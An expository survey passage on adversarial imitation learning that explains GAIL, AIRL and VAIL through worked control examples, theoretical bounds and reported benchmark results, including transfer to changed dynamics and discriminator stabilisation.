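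Now suppose the learner's gain has risen from 0.15 to 0.25, so it multiplies the state by 0.95 at each step and never leaves the range. The crude discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state, the reward is the same everywhere, and learning stops at a gain of 0.25, short of the expert's 0.7. A finer discriminator could still detect a difference, because the learner spends 45 steps between 0.001 and 0.01 and the expert spends only four. States in that band would then earn less reward than states closer to zero. How closely the learner matches the expert therefore depends on which differences the discriminator can detect.

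### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives rewards for some of the tasks, averaged over at least 50 runs, with $\lambda=0$.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
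| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage is largest when demonstrations are scarce. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because 30% of its data was held out to decide when to stop training, which left roughly 140 state-action pairs to learn from when there were four demonstrations. Even so, cloning beat GAIL on Reacher with 4 and with 18 demonstrations. Rewarding randomness improved GAIL's scores in those two cases, to −32.4 and −5.0 at the best settings, but cloning still scored higher.

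GAIL needed extensive training in the environment. On Hopper, it took 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps, to learn from about 200 demonstrated pairs. A real robot taking 20 actions per second would have to run non-stop for two weeks to complete that many steps. The humanoid task took 75 million steps.

The learners were also tested on the same simulated tasks they had trained on. Their scores are good evidence that GAIL corrects the learner's own errors, but they do not measure how it handles pushes or unfamiliar starting states.

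### Horizon and sample size

Occupancy measures make it easy to see how a mismatch affects the total reward, which is just $\sum\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Scale both measures to add up to 1, and let $\delta$ be the sum of the absolute differences between them. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$|\text{reward}(\text{expert})-\text{reward}(\text{learner})|\;\le\;\frac{R_{\max}\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

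The gap grows linearly with the effective horizon. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved such a bound for GAIL, proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$. Their bound for cloning is quadratic in the horizon, proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The two bounds are hard to compare directly because $\varepsilon$ means something different in each. For cloning, $\varepsilon$ is the on-expert error, and the extra factor accounts for drift. For GAIL, $\varepsilon$ is the divergence between occupancy measures, which already includes drift, and the learner has to practice in the environment to reduce it. Xu and colleagues note that the result does not make GAIL better overall. In their tests on three simulated movement tasks, cloning from three demonstrations fell behind GAIL as the horizon grew, but cloning from many demonstrations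 was competitive.

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning does not always incur the quadratic penalty either. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) take that result to mean that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. In their account, interaction helps when the learner is too small to represent that policy. However, their algorithm queries the expert, which GAIL does not, so its results do not carry over directly.

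#### Learning from a single demonstration

Adversarial methods sometimes match the expert after seeing one run of 1,000 steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, explain this for a relative of GAIL that measures the difference between occupancies by total variation. They consider tasks with finitely many states in which a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out, much as a fall ends a walking robot's run. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the learner's expected shortfall in total reward is then at most of order

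$$\min\{1,\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/n}\},$$

however long the task is.

Cloning has no expert action to copy in a state that the demonstrations miss. But a learner that must match the states the expert visits later can still learn the right action there, because a wrong one would trap it in the bad state.

This depends on how the states connect. If no action leads from one state to another, later steps provide no guidance. For such tasks, the worst-case shortfall is of order $\min\{T, T\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/n}\}$, which grows linearly with the horizon. Xu and colleagues prove that this bound is tight.

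#### What demonstrations and practice each contribute

A discriminator can also overfit when demonstrations are few. According to the 2020 analysis, a simple discriminator generalises better from little data but misses differences in behaviour. At the extreme, a discriminator that always outputs the same number would score every policy the same as the expert. In the accompanying tests, a moderate penalty on how steeply the discriminator's output changes worked better than no penalty or a strong one. VAIL restricts the discriminator differently.

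Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate the contributions of demonstrations and practice. Their algorithm uses demonstrations to learn a reward and practice to learn a model of the dynamics. Suppose the total reward of a run is at most 1 and the learner may fall short of the expert by $\Delta$. The number of demonstrations needed is then of order

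$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The corresponding bound for cloning has the number of candidate policies in place of $|\mathcal{R}|$. Practice thus saves demonstrations when the goal of a task is simpler to describe than the behaviour that achieves it.

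Li and colleagues also prove a limit to this saving: the learner needs at least on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\Delta^2$ demonstrations. When the expert's results vary from run to run, halving the shortfall $\Delta$ therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations, however much the learner practices.

### Attempts to reduce the practice

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute much of GAIL's need for experience to TRPO, which discards each batch after a single policy update. They store and reuse old experience, and they use the network that estimates future reward as the discriminator too. On a simulated two-legged walker with 100 demonstrations, their learner reached the expert's level within about 200,000 steps, while GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off lower. This result comes from one task, and the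 learner's scores varied widely during training.

Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn considerably faster when it started from a cloned policy. Later experiments found little benefit, because the policy gets worse again early in training. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the first updates, which change an already sensible policy to follow a reward that is still random.

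Their remedy is to take the starting reward from the cloned policy as well, as $\log\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid s)$. This works because of an identity. If the expert picks actions at random but strongly prefers those with high long-term value, in a precise sense known as soft optimality, then

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s,a)-V(s)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V(s)$ the value of state $s$, and $s'$ the next state. Over a run the $V$ terms cancel, except for the one at the start, which the policy cannot influence. So $\log\pi_E$ ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and the cloned policy supplies an estimate of it.

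On eight simulated tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods, and on four it came close to the expert with far less practice. The theoretical bound contains a ratio of how often the cloned policy and the expert visit a state, taken at the state where it is largest. If the cloned policy drifts into a state the expert never visits, which is when help is most needed, that ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Xu and colleagues still describe the need for extensive practice as a significant limitation of adversarial imitation.

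### Rare failures

GAIL compares averages over many runs. If one run in a hundred ends in a crash, about 99% of the learner's data can still look like the expert's, so the discriminator has little data that distinguishes the learner from the expert.

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) looked for such failures on five simulated tasks. They ran each policy 50 times and averaged the worst tenth of the runs, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds this measure, computed from the discriminator's scores, to GAIL's objective. The table reports rewards, so higher is better.

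| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the expert's on every task except Walker. In a larger sample of 250 runs, GAIL's cost distribution had a heavier tail than the expert's on Hopper and Humanoid, meaning that very bad runs were more common. It had no heavy tail on Reacher.

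Each figure in the table is based on about five runs, and the original experiments do not show the same heavy tail. With the same 240 demonstrations and 1,500 rounds on Humanoid, Ho and Ermon reported an average of 10,362 with a standard deviation of only 61 over 50 runs. A policy whose worst tenth averaged 1,299 could not have had such a small standard deviation. GAIL training can therefore produce heavy tails, but does not always do so. A good average score does not rule them out, so anyone deploying a GAIL policy would have to check the worst runs separately.

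### New starts, pushes and changed dynamics

The proofs for GAIL and its relatives guarantee a bound on the average reward under the starting states and dynamics of training. This guarantee can cover states that the demonstrations miss, but it does not show that a particular run will return to the expert's path after a push, which is the kind of guarantee Abyaneh and colleagues mean.

The occupancy measure doesn't determine what a policy does in states it never visits. In those states $\rho(s,a)$ is zero for every action, so the formula that recovers the policy becomes zero divided by zero, and any action is compatible with a perfect match. Suppose a learner in the worked example applies the expert's correction, $u=-0.7x$, within 0.01 of zero and no correction farther out. From the demonstrated start it follows the expert exactly, so GAIL's penalty on the difference in occupancy is zero.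 But if a push moves the state to 0.02, it grows by 20% per step and reaches about 1.9 after 25 steps.

GAIL would not necessarily find this policy. Its actions are partly random during training, so it also visits nearby states and can learn to return from them. A neural network may then extend the correction to states further out, and a learner restricted to $u=-kx$ would have to extend it, because the same gain applies everywhere. This recovery comes from exploration or from the form of the policy, since the objective does not require it at distances the learner never reached in training.

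The equation for valid occupancy measures contains the dynamics $P$, so the same policy produces a different occupancy measure when the robot carries a heavier load, and the expert's old one may no longer be achievable. The learner would have to train again, but a finished GAIL run provides little useful reward signal for this. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 on every state-action pair they visit, so its reward no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

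## AIRL: recovering a reward that survives changed dynamics

GAIL does not produce a reliable reward for retraining a robot when its dynamics change. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to produce one. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same demonstrations, and some of them lead to the wrong behaviour under new dynamics.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Take any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to each state, and use it to alter a reward $r$:

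$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is called *reward shaping*. Like the value terms in the last section, the added terms cancel over a run except at the start. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, so we cannot tell from an optimal expert's demonstrations which reward the expert was following.

The worked example shows why this matters. Suppose the expert controls $x'=1.2x+u$ and maximises the total of $-(x^2+1.79u^2)$, which penalises both distance from zero and effort. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is $u=-0.7x$, the expert's policy from before. Shaping this reward with $\Phi(x)=-2.5x^2$ turns it into

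$$-4.29\,(u+0.7x)^2,$$

which penalises only departures from the expert's action. Both rewards lead to the same policy.

If 1.2 becomes 1.8, a robot that keeps the copied gain of 0.7 multiplies its deviation by 1.1 at each step. Retraining on the shaped reward does not help, because repeating the expert's old action still earns the maximum of zero at every step. Retraining on the original reward gives a new gain of about 1.35, which multiplies the deviation by about 0.45 per step.

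Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of those dynamics. The shaped reward above is not disentangled, because it contains the expert's response to one particular system.

### A reward inside the discriminator

AIRL alternates between training a discriminator and training a policy, as GAIL does, but it gives the discriminator a fixed form:

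$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The current policy supplies $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability it assigns to the action, so training the discriminator adjusts only $f$. The learner's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The learner therefore maximises $f$ plus a bonus for acting randomly.

Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But this now means that $\exp f=\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so $f$ still holds information about the expert. According to the identity in the last section, $\log\pi_E$ is the true reward shaped by the value function $V$. Without further restrictions, $f$ would therefore have the same flaw as the shaped reward in the worked example. To separate the reward from the shaping, AIRL splits $f$ into two learned functions:

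$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which has the same form. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant. To train a new policy, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

The proof assumes that training finds the best possible $f$ and that the dynamics are *decomposable*, meaning that every two states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Without this condition, the data may not determine how $f$ splits into $g$ and $h$.

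Two theorems explain why $g$ takes only the state as input. If the true reward depends only on the state and the training dynamics are decomposable, then any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Conversely, any reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics can depend only on the state.

Fu and colleagues proved the converse with a small example. From a state S, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ leads to state B, and both lead back to S. Being in A earns 1 and being in B earns −1. Shaping can move these rewards to the actions, so that choosing $a$ earns 1 and choosing $b$ earns −1. If the dynamics change so that $a$ leads to B, a policy trained on the shaped reward still chooses $a$ and earns −1 on every loop under the original reward.

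### Results in changed environments

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point moves through a maze to a goal, and a wall forces it to go around on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and its two front legs are shrunk and disabled for the test. The table gives their reported mean scores over five runs.

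| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward, retrained | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward, retrained | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, retrained | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. With the state-action reward, it did not move forward, and in the maze the same reward encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

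The comparison with GAIL is uneven because only the AIRL policies were trained in the changed environment. The two AIRL rows are a fairer test of the theory, since they differ only in what the reward can depend on, and the gap between their scores is large. On the ant, however, the policy trained with the state-only reward scored only about 40% as high as the one trained with the true reward.

When the dynamics do not change, AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a state-action reward scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah and 1,239 on the normal ant, compared with 1,643 and 1,359 for GAIL. The state-only version scored 892 on HalfCheetah, so restricting the reward to states helps with transfer but can make ordinary imitation worse.

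### The policy still has to be retrained

AIRL's reward transfers to changed dynamics, but the policy it learned under the old dynamics has no special robustness to the change. *oIRL* (2020) tested this by moving AIRL policies to altered ants without retraining. On an ant with one shortened leg, the policy scored 134, compared with 335 for a policy trained on the true reward. On an ant with legs twice as long, it scored −12, compared with 143.

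On a real robot, AIRL therefore suits a lasting change, such as a damaged leg or a new load, if the robot can retrain safely in the new conditions or engineers have an accurate simulator of them. It does not help a van that hits ice halfway round a bend, because the van is still running the old policy. Abyaneh and colleagues describe AIRL as robust to changed dynamics, but this evidence supports that claim only for the recovered reward. Retraining also provides no proof of closed-loop stability. In the worked example, the best policy for the recovered reward happens to be stable, but an algorithm that only approximates the best policy may return an unstable one.

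### Tasks in which effort matters

A state-only reward cannot represent a preference for small actions. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards for walking robots usually penalize large actions, and that large torques can be dangerous on real machines.

The worked example has the same problem. The controller can reach any state in one step, and a state-only reward does not penalise large actions, so the best next state is the same wherever it starts. Such a reward therefore cannot make halving the deviation the single best behaviour. Retraining on $-x^2$ after the change to 1.8 would give $u=-1.8x$, which returns the state to zero in one step. This is stable but much more abrupt than anything the expert did, and a real motor might not be strong enough to do it.

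Qureshi and colleagues repeated the disabled-ant experiment and found that the policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward sometimes flipped the ant over. That policy scored 176, compared with 433 for the expert. Their own method scored 348 with a reward that depends on both state and action. Its shaping term uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much the robot's actions influence what happens next. The AIRL theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state, so this result doesn't contradict them. If effort is part of the true reward, a reward that transfers has to include it.

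### When do demonstrations determine the reward?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that decomposability is not always sufficient. In their three-state example, the middle state leads to all three states with equal probability, and the other two lead only to themselves. All the states are linked, yet the reward remains ambiguous. They instead require the matrix $P-I$ to have rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to argue that large environments meet this condition with high probability.

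The rank condition is not sufficient either. The example with states S, A and B satisfies it. Ignoring discounting, adding 2 to the reward in S and subtracting 2 in both A and B doesn't change the expert's choice, because every loop passes through S once and through either A or B once. But if new dynamics allow the robot to stay where it is, the true reward favours staying in A, while the altered one favours staying in S. Decomposability correctly excludes this case, since no state leads to both S and A in one step. A high probability of meeting the rank condition therefore does not establish that AIRL's reward will transfer.

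Zhang and colleagues also found that training AIRL with the reinforcement-learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for randomness to the learner's reward, improved imitation but produced rewards that transferred poorly. They prove that if the expert maximised reward alone while the learner also receives this bonus, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and hence on the old dynamics. They therefore recover the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used without the bonus, and then train a policy in the new environment with SAC. In five transfer tests with mazes and ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

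### Rewards that work only for the current learner

Even under unchanged dynamics, a new policy may fail to learn from AIRL's final reward. During training, the discriminator learns mainly from the current policy's mistakes and can stop penalizing those of earlier policies. A new policy starts by making those early mistakes again, and the final reward may not correct them. Fu and colleagues observed this problem and reduced it somewhat by also training the discriminator on data from the previous 20 rounds.

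Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as a general weakness of adversarial methods. Their project page, *trust region irl*, compares AIRL's score during training with the score of a policy retrained on the finished reward. On Hopper, the score fell from 0.68 in training to 0.12 after retraining, and on the ant it fell from 0.59 to 0.10. Retraining with the ant's legs disabled gave 0.42, which is surprisingly higher than the 0.10 for the intact ant.

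An alternative, TRIRL, keeps the current policy optimal for the current reward, if the calculations are exact. At each step, it first makes a large change to the reward, towards what distinguishes the expert from the learner. It then improves the policy within a limited distance of the old one. Finally, it shrinks the change in the reward until the new policy is exactly optimal for the resulting reward. This avoids both a full round of reinforcement learning at each step and a reward that applies only to the latest learner. On the disabled ant, TRIRL scored 0.89, about twice AIRL's score.

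*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, complicates the contrast between AIRL and GAIL. New policies reached unfamiliar destinations in 59% of runs when trained on one version of AIRL's reward and in 62% when trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator signal, compared with 9% for random actions. A GAIL discriminator can therefore still be useful, perhaps because training stops before its output reaches 1/2 everywhere. The standard form of AIRL, with a state-only $g$, did best at 81%. These tests changed the destination, so they are only indirect evidence about changed dynamics.

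### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Observing the expert under more than one set of dynamics can also resolve the ambiguity. In the worked example, the original and shaped rewards both predict a gain of 0.7 when the system multiplies the state by 1.2. When the multiplier is 1.8, the original reward predicts 1.35 and the shaped reward predicts 0.7, so a demonstration under those dynamics would show which is right.

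Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that chooses the dynamics in which the expert should demonstrate next. It tries each available option in turn, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They proved that the learner's shortfall under new dynamics has two components. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, so more demonstrations under those dynamics cannot reduce it.

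The tests used small random environments with 20 states, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, when the training dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree.

| Method | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Inverse RL, dynamics chosen actively from the start | 2.9 |
| Inverse RL, each dynamics in turn | 3.2 |
| Behavioural cloning, one dynamics | 15.1 |
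| Inverse RL, one dynamics | 18.2 |
| GAIL, one dynamics | 26.6 |

When the demonstrations came from a single set of dynamics, learning a reward and retraining on it did slightly worse than copying the expert's actions. Variety in the demonstrations mattered far more than choosing them cleverly. These experiments do not directly test AIRL's state-only theorems, because they did not include AIRL and their rewards could depend on actions as well as states. But they show that inverse reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee transfer.

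A demonstration can be useful even if the expert fails. From a set of 100 random mazes, the algorithm often chose ones with unreachable goals. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations on mazes taken in turn.

### When the expert's robot differs from the learner's

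AIRL's transfer experiments assume that the expert and the learner share the same dynamics until training is over. In practice they may differ from the start, for example when a car learns from recordings of a different model. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, compared such a learner with one whose demonstrations come from its own dynamics. The difference in their total rewards is at most

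$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size at any step. The distance $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, for the state and action where this sum is largest.

The bound is tight, but it grows quickly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, a distance of 0.01 allows the returns to differ by 99, when the maximum return is 100. If the dynamics are deterministic, any change in an action's result gives the maximum distance of 2, however small the physical difference, and the bound is uninformative.

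Viano and colleagues therefore proposed training the learner against an opponent that controls some of its actions. The learner has to match the expert's state visits despite this interference, which is equivalent to preparing for the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of its own. In their experiments, performance under mismatched dynamics was more stable than with standard inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike AIRL's reward, the resulting policy is meant to cope with a range of dynamics without retraining, but the engineer must choose the size of that range in advance.

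## VAIL and the stability of adversarial training

GAIL and AIRL both train the learner on a discriminator's output, which is useful only if the discriminator is neither too weak nor too strong. A weak discriminator misses differences between the learner and the expert. If the discriminator is too strong, it separates the two so easily that its output gives the learner little information about how to improve. Peng and colleagues designed VAIL to solve this second problem.

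### When the discriminator is too accurate

If the discriminator separates expert from learner perfectly, $D$ is 0 for everything the learner does, and so is the reward $-\log(1-D)$. Steering a van halfway back to the middle of the road then gets the same reward as steering it into the ditch, so the policy update favors neither.

The problem was already known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator and inspired GAIL. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proved that a perfect discriminator exists when real and generated data do not overlap. In its experiments, a new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images were very good. The tutorial *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) shows a case in which the generator's gradient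 then shrank by five orders of magnitude.

The opposite error causes the reward spikes described earlier, because an overconfident discriminator can give near-perfect scores to poor behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also cite a proof that GAIL's gradients can explode when the policy is deterministic.

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to the discriminator's inputs so that the expert's and learner's data overlap. But the right amount is hard to choose, because a little noise has no effect when the learner is far from the expert, and a lot of noise hides the details that matter once the learner is close.

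### The variational discriminator bottleneck

Peng and colleagues adjust the noise automatically. An encoder network turns each state $s$ into a normal distribution over codes $z$, with mean $\mu(s)$. The discriminator sees only a random code from this distribution. An *information bottleneck* caps the *mutual information* between states and codes, which is how much a code reveals about the state it came from, at $I_c$.

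Mutual information is hard to compute, so training uses an upper bound. The bound is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each state's code distribution $E(z\mid s)$ and a fixed standard normal distribution $r(z)$. It is zero when every state produces the same distribution, because the codes then reveal nothing. The full objective is

$$\min_{D,E}\max_{\beta\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[-\log D(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log(1-D(z))]+\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{KL}(E(z\mid s)\,\|\,r(z))]-I_c\big),$$

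where the last average covers expert and learner states equally. After each gradient step on the discriminator and encoder, the penalty weight changes by

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+\alpha_\beta(\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{KL}]-I_c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_\beta$ is a small step size. If the codes carry too much information, $\beta$ rises and the penalty grows. If they carry less than the cap allows, $\beta$ falls. The learner's reward is $-\log(1-D(\mu(s)))$, which uses the mean code so that the noise does not reach the policy. This discriminator judges states alone, without actions.

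Telling two equally likely sources apart without error takes one bit of information, so a cap below one bit rules out perfect separation. Peng and colleagues set $I_c=0.5$. Suppose the code is a single number with variance 1, and the encoder centres the expert's codes on $+1$ and the learner's on $-1$. The KL divergence is then exactly 0.5. The two distributions overlap, so even the best discriminator classifies only about 84% of the codes correctly. The reward now increases with partial progress, from 0.13 (instead of zero) for a typical learner state to 0.69 for a state with a code halfway between the centres and 2.13 for a typical expert state.

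Peng and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a tight enough cap keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing. The proof applies to a generator that receives gradients through the discriminator, whereas VAIL's policy receives only rewards, so it supports VAIL by analogy.

### Motion capture, video and mazes

In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom learned to copy human motion-capture clips. Each adversarial learner saw one clip per skill, or about 100 samples. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians, over three training runs for the adversarial methods.

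| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noisy inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
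| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

VAIL beat plain GAIL on all five skills and nearly always beat the other stabilisers. On running, though, it did only about as well as a gradient penalty alone, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. Policies trained on the hand-written reward still did better than VAIL on the three acrobatic skills. Behavioural cloning failed on all five skills, even with 10,000 samples of states and actions from policies trained on that reward.

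Some of the improvement came from the network design. When Peng and colleagues reimplemented an earlier adversarial method with its original discriminator architecture, its backflip error was 1.33. Their own architecture reduced the error to 0.74 before they added the bottleneck.

In a harder test, the learner saw only a synthetic video of a running character, in frames of 64 by 64 pixels. It learned to run with VAIL, but not with GAIL or a reward based on pixel differences. The automatic adjustment of $\beta$ also mattered, since small fixed values gave the same results as GAIL, and large ones sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

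The bottleneck can also go into AIRL's discriminator. Peng and colleagues learned a reward in one maze and used it to train a new policy in a mirror image of that maze. In a maze with two internal walls, the new policy scored −0.2 with AIRL's reward, 74.0 with the bottleneck added, and 156.5 with both the bottleneck and a gradient penalty. The expert scored 153.2. But the policy scored 62.3 with the noisy encoder and no cap, and the scores varied by more than 30 points between runs, so it is unclear how much the cap itself contributed. In the simpler maze, a gradient penalty helped AIRL as much as the bottleneck did.

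*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) used VAIL as a baseline on Atari games. On two of them, BeamRider and DemonAttack, VAIL never reached expert-level play that lasted until the end of training.

### Half a million trained agents

Papers that introduce a new stabiliser usually make many smaller changes too, so the stabiliser's own effect is hard to isolate. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. They compared seven ways of regularising the discriminator but did not include VAIL's information bottleneck, so the study does not show where VAIL would rank.

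Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each network layer can amplify its input, did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, did about as well as the gradient penalty. This surprised Orsini and colleagues because they had not seen either used for adversarial imitation. The learners did very well without any stabiliser on the four easiest walking and running tasks, which are the tasks most often used to test new stabilisers.

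The source of the demonstrations also mattered. Orsini and colleagues compared human demonstrations with those from a trained program on two simulated-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Human demonstrations worked better with smaller, more strongly regularized discriminators. The best reward formula was AIRL's for the program's demonstrations and GAIL's for the human ones.

They suggest this is because the learner may not be able to match the human data exactly. People pause to think, and the human demonstrators could end a run when they judged the task complete, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. AIRL's formula corresponds to a KL divergence, which is infinite if the learner visits any state that the expert never visits, whereas GAIL's corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds $\log 2$.

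The finding covers only two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations may have been failures. It still weakens much of the evidence for GAIL and AIRL, whose original tests used demonstrations generated by programs. The criticism applies less to VAIL's motion-capture results, since those clips came from people.

Orsini and colleagues also found that GAIL's reward can favour survival over imitation. Because $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, every extra step adds reward, so a walking robot gets more just by not falling. This bias may explain part of GAIL's success on tasks such as Hopper. In their tests, treating the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward removed the effect.

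### A search for better reward formulas

Most attempts to stabilise training change the discriminator. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a better way to turn its output into a reward. They wrote the reward as a function of $\ell=\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which, for an optimal discriminator, is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's for a given state-action pair.

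A language model combined and altered existing formulas. Each candidate trained a set of policies on a small version of the game Space Invaders, and the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert survived to the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell)+1\big).$$

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning). The formulas give these rewards:

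| Formula | $\ell=-2$ | $\ell=0$ | $\ell=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

DAIL's reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for behaviour very unlike the expert's, which seems to conflict with VAIL, where a learner far from the expert avoids zero rewards. But Chirra and colleagues found that most of the learner's behaviour during training fell between $\ell=-1$ and $\ell=0$, where DAIL's formula still rewards improvement. Near $\ell=-2$, behaviour was close to random, and they argue that GAIL's small positive reward there only adds noise.

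DAIL also did well on tasks outside the search, but its advantage over GAIL depended on how the discriminator was regularised. On three small games, it did better than GAIL with weight decay, spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty, and worse with an entropy bonus or no regularisation. With spectral normalisation, the best option in the Orsini study, GAIL reached only 32% of the expert's score on these games. The best regulariser on one benchmark is therefore not a reliable choice for another.

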